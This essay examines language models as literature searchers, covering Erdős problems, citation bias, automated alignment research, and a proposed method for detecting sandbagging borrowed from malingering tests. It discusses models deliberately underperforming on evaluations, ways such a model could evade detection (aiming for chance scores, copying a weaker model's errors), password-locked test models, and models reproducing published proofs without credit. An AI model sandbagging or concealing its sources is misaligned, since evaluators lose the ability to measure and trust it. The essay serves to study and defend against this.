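Language models can match ideas that different authors express in different words. The best-documented examples involve problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who scattered them through more than 1,000 papers. Since 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected them on a website. An "open" label on the site means only that Bloom knows of no paper that solves the problem.

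In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be open, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* He gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page, and it found a published solution on the first attempt. The problem came from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, and few people would have had the patience to follow them up. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used the model to find solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11 more.

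According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, described them as "previously unsolved". Bloom called that "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil's post soon disappeared. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Bloom still thought the literature search was useful and impressive in its own right.

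The searches found results that keyword searches would probably have missed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gives several examples. The solution to Problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that proved something more general about a different class of functions and did not mention Erdős or his problem. GPT-5 made the connection and helped the mathematicians check that the paper's definitions were broad enough to cover the problem. For Problem 750, it found a partial result about a slightly different question and supplied the short argument linking the two. The answer to Problem 1043 was a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the proof was in a 1959 paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

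Mathematicians also began to post unsuccessful searches on Bloom's website. If several models fail to find a solution, this is some evidence that nobody has published one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls this a "soft certificate".

Searching the older literature for alignment tools is harder than searching it for solutions to Erdős problems. An Erdős problem has an exact statement, and a mathematician can check whether a theorem answers it. Alignment problems are mostly stated loosely, and researchers may need to run experiments to learn whether an old method is useful.

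### Seven hundred problems at once

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) attempted this on a much larger scale and counted the failures as well as the successes. In December 2025 the team, led by Google DeepMind, ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom then listed as open. Aletheia writes an answer and checks it with a second language-model process, the verifier. The verifier marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians graded these and set 12 aside as ambiguous, leaving 200.

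| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to what Erdős meant | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, only 13 were meaningfully correct, and nine of those were already in the literature. In five cases Aletheia found the published solution itself, and in four it produced a solution that people later found in an older source. The other four of the 13 seem to be new, though two of them solve only part of a problem.

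Checking the proofs was easier than finding out whether they were new and addressed the right question. At one point the team counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as people found earlier ones. One problem came up in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved it. Another was nearly the same as a question set for candidates for China's 2012 olympiad team. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that mathematicians solved even the remaining four long ago but never bothered to publish.

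They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces work from its training data without crediting it. They found no signs of copying in the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for the four rediscovered solutions, but the model could still have learned those solutions in training. This makes rediscovery harder to distinguish from borrowing than it is with a person, who can be asked what they had read. A large model's training data may include much of the published literature, and even its developers may be unable to tell whether a particular paper influenced an answer.

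In one case a model almost certainly reproduced a published proof. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about an error-correcting code that had puzzled them for years. After several wrong attempts, it gave an elegant proof that the code needs at least half as many checks as the graph behind it has points. They were very excited until they learned that Noga Alon had published exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, but GPT-5 Pro named his paper when they asked it in a new conversation. Searching separately for sources after a model has produced an idea is therefore an easy precaution.

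Research proposals are at least as vulnerable, because they contain no proof that someone might recognise. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for earlier versions of 50 proposals written by language models. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work without crediting it. An uncredited copy could still help someone looking for neglected methods, but only if they can trace it to the original work and learn its results.

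Models have since gone beyond finding old answers. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, mathematicians had used related techniques to solve other important problems. Alignment researchers would like to see this kind of repurposing, though this example comes from mathematics, where a proof settles whether the borrowed tool works.

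### Papers that models pass over

A model could still be a poor guide to neglected work if it keeps recommending the same papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 real papers on a machine learning technique. Each prompt showed a model 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and asked for a short review or opinion piece citing at most ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the author names, shuffled the dates and hid the citation counts.

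Eleven models from three companies cited very similar sets of papers. The most popular tenth of papers received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the model had chosen at random. Some papers never appeared in a model's reviews, though the model had seen each of them about 30 times. Combining models from different companies only partly reduced this concentration, and the best combination still had 55% of the excess over random choice.

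The models were not shown citation counts, so the experiment shows a shared preference for certain titles and abstracts rather than for famous papers. That preference may just reflect quality or relevance. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no detectable common preference, but one of them did most of that work, which weakens the comparison.

In a pilot with no limit on the number of citations, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. The bias appeared only when models had to pick a limited number of papers. Someone looking for neglected work should therefore ask for every relevant paper rather than the best ten.

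There is also evidence that AI narrows what scientists study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, compared papers that used AI with others among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less in response to them. AI work seemed to concentrate in areas with plentiful data. Most of it used older forms of machine learning to analyse data rather than language models to search for papers, so the findings are only weak evidence on whether machine search narrows what researchers read. However, machine search might similarly neglect old literatures with few digitised texts.

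*ResearchBench* (2025) provides more direct evidence about searching, because it tested whether models could pick out papers that could inspire a hypothesis. In 23% of the errors that the researchers analysed, the model missed a helpful paper from another discipline that used different terms. GPT-5's success with Problem 515 suggests that newer models are better at this, but it was one of a few successes chosen to illustrate a point.

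### Automated alignment research

Nobody seems to have published a machine search of older disciplines for alignment methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came nearest in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, where they tasked AI agents with reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking. Before each project, four "librarian" agents surveyed earlier work and wrote a short guide to each method they found. Five researcher agents then spent up to 48 hours reading the guides, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results.

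The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems for which human researchers had submitted ideas, though the humans had no chance to revise theirs. The literature survey seemed to help. When Chen and colleagues removed it from a project on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 29.4% with the survey. But they ran each version only once, and the full system closed 23.3% of the gap in another comparison, so part of the difference may be chance.

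The agents mostly found what was already popular. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. This is unsurprising, because none of the librarians was instructed to search psychology, economics or any other older discipline. One covered general methods of safety training, the second covered methods for the particular problem, the third covered the problem's causes and measurement, and the last covered "recent adjacent work".

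Chen and colleagues also showed that agents can move away from familiar methods when told to. In two further runs, they accepted a method only if another model rated it novel enough. The winning methods scored 64 and 66 out of 100 for novelty, while the ordinary winning methods and the human ideas had both scored about 40. In simulated conversations, the novel method for power seeking worked much better than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy worked worse. The novelty score measures distance from known methods, so it would not necessarily favour an old idea from elsewhere.

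A librarian that reads only work from older disciplines would be easy to add. At the reported price of about $4 per agent per hour, a full run of five researcher agents costs about $960 in model fees, so a team could afford enough repeated runs to tell a real effect from luck. The team should also test the results on other models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Import AI (2026) reports that the study's best method produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

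### A search procedure

These results, together with the case histories of borrowing, suggest a procedure with six steps. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Restate the problem without the field's vocabulary | Different terms hid relevant papers in *ResearchBench* and the solution to Problem 515. Nobody has measured how much restating helps. |
| List disciplines that have faced it | Very little. This depends on the judgment of people or models. |
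| Search each discipline in its own terms | Good in mathematics. In alignment, a single comparison by Chen and colleagues, limited to recent work. |
| Check which assumptions carry over | Case histories, especially debate, where theorists could tell in advance which proofs would survive. |
| Run the old method as a baseline | Good. Such tests showed that linear probes often match or beat sparse autoencoders. |
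| Record failures | Mathematicians already do this for Erdős problems, but nobody has measured the benefit. |

Alignment researchers say a model is sandbagging when it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Bergemann and colleagues analysed when a system would have a reason to do this, but an evaluator also needs to detect it. Stated without the field's vocabulary, the problem is that someone can do a task but pretends they can't, and the examiner sees only their answers.

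At least three groups outside AI have dealt with people hiding their abilities, which alignment researchers call sandbagging when a model does it. Neuropsychologists test for malingering, such as faking memory loss after an accident to get compensation. Economists who studied Soviet planning found that factory managers hid how much they could produce, because a good year led to a higher target the next year. They call this the ratchet effect. Golfers sometimes play badly on purpose to keep a generous handicap, and they also call this sandbagging. A search for "sandbagging" would therefore find the golf example but could easily miss the other two.

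The searcher would next ask a model for every paper it can find on detecting malingering, including old and foreign-language ones, and check the originals. A good search should turn up forced-choice testing, which Loren Pankratz and colleagues described in 1975 for patients who claimed to be deaf. The examiner asks questions with two possible answers. Someone who can't do the task will guess and get about half right. On 100 questions, the probability of getting 35 or fewer right by guessing is about 0.2%. A score that low suggests the person knew the right answers and avoided them.

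Several of the method's assumptions need checking before anyone uses it on a language model. Models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so the examiner must randomise the order. A model may also score below 50% without deliberately underperforming if the questions involve popular misconceptions. The most serious problem is that a model trying to hide its ability can aim for 50%. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models can be prompted or trained to hit a chosen score. Psychologists had already encountered this problem, because many people who fake memory loss don't score below chance.

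The psychologists' method of comparing a person's errors with the difficulty of the questions may transfer better. Suppose two models each get about 72% right overall. One scores 95% on easy questions, 70% on moderate ones and 50% on hard ones, while the other scores about 72% on each. Limited ability would be expected to produce the first pattern, so the second is suspicious. The examiner would have to measure difficulty by testing weaker models, because a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model. A model that copied a weaker model's mistakes question by question would still escape detection.

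To run this as a baseline, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they know about. They already make these by fine-tuning a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They could mix such models with others that never had the ability, set the threshold for suspicion in advance, and compare the difficulty check with existing methods. In one of these methods, researchers fine-tune the model on a few correct answers and check whether its performance suddenly recovers. In another, they add random noise to the weights, which sometimes makes a sandbagging model do better. The searchers should also look for anyone who has already tried malingering tests on language models.

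The searches of the other two literatures would probably be recorded as failures. Golf's handicap system counts only a player's best 8 of the last 20 rounds, but AI evaluators already know to take a model's best performance over several attempts. Economists' remedies for the ratchet effect rely on designing better rewards, which Bergemann and colleagues have begun to do for AI systems. Each entry needs only the problem, the literature, the search terms and models used, the hours spent and the reason for stopping. With a few hundred entries, researchers could calculate the share of searches that find nothing, which they don't yet know.
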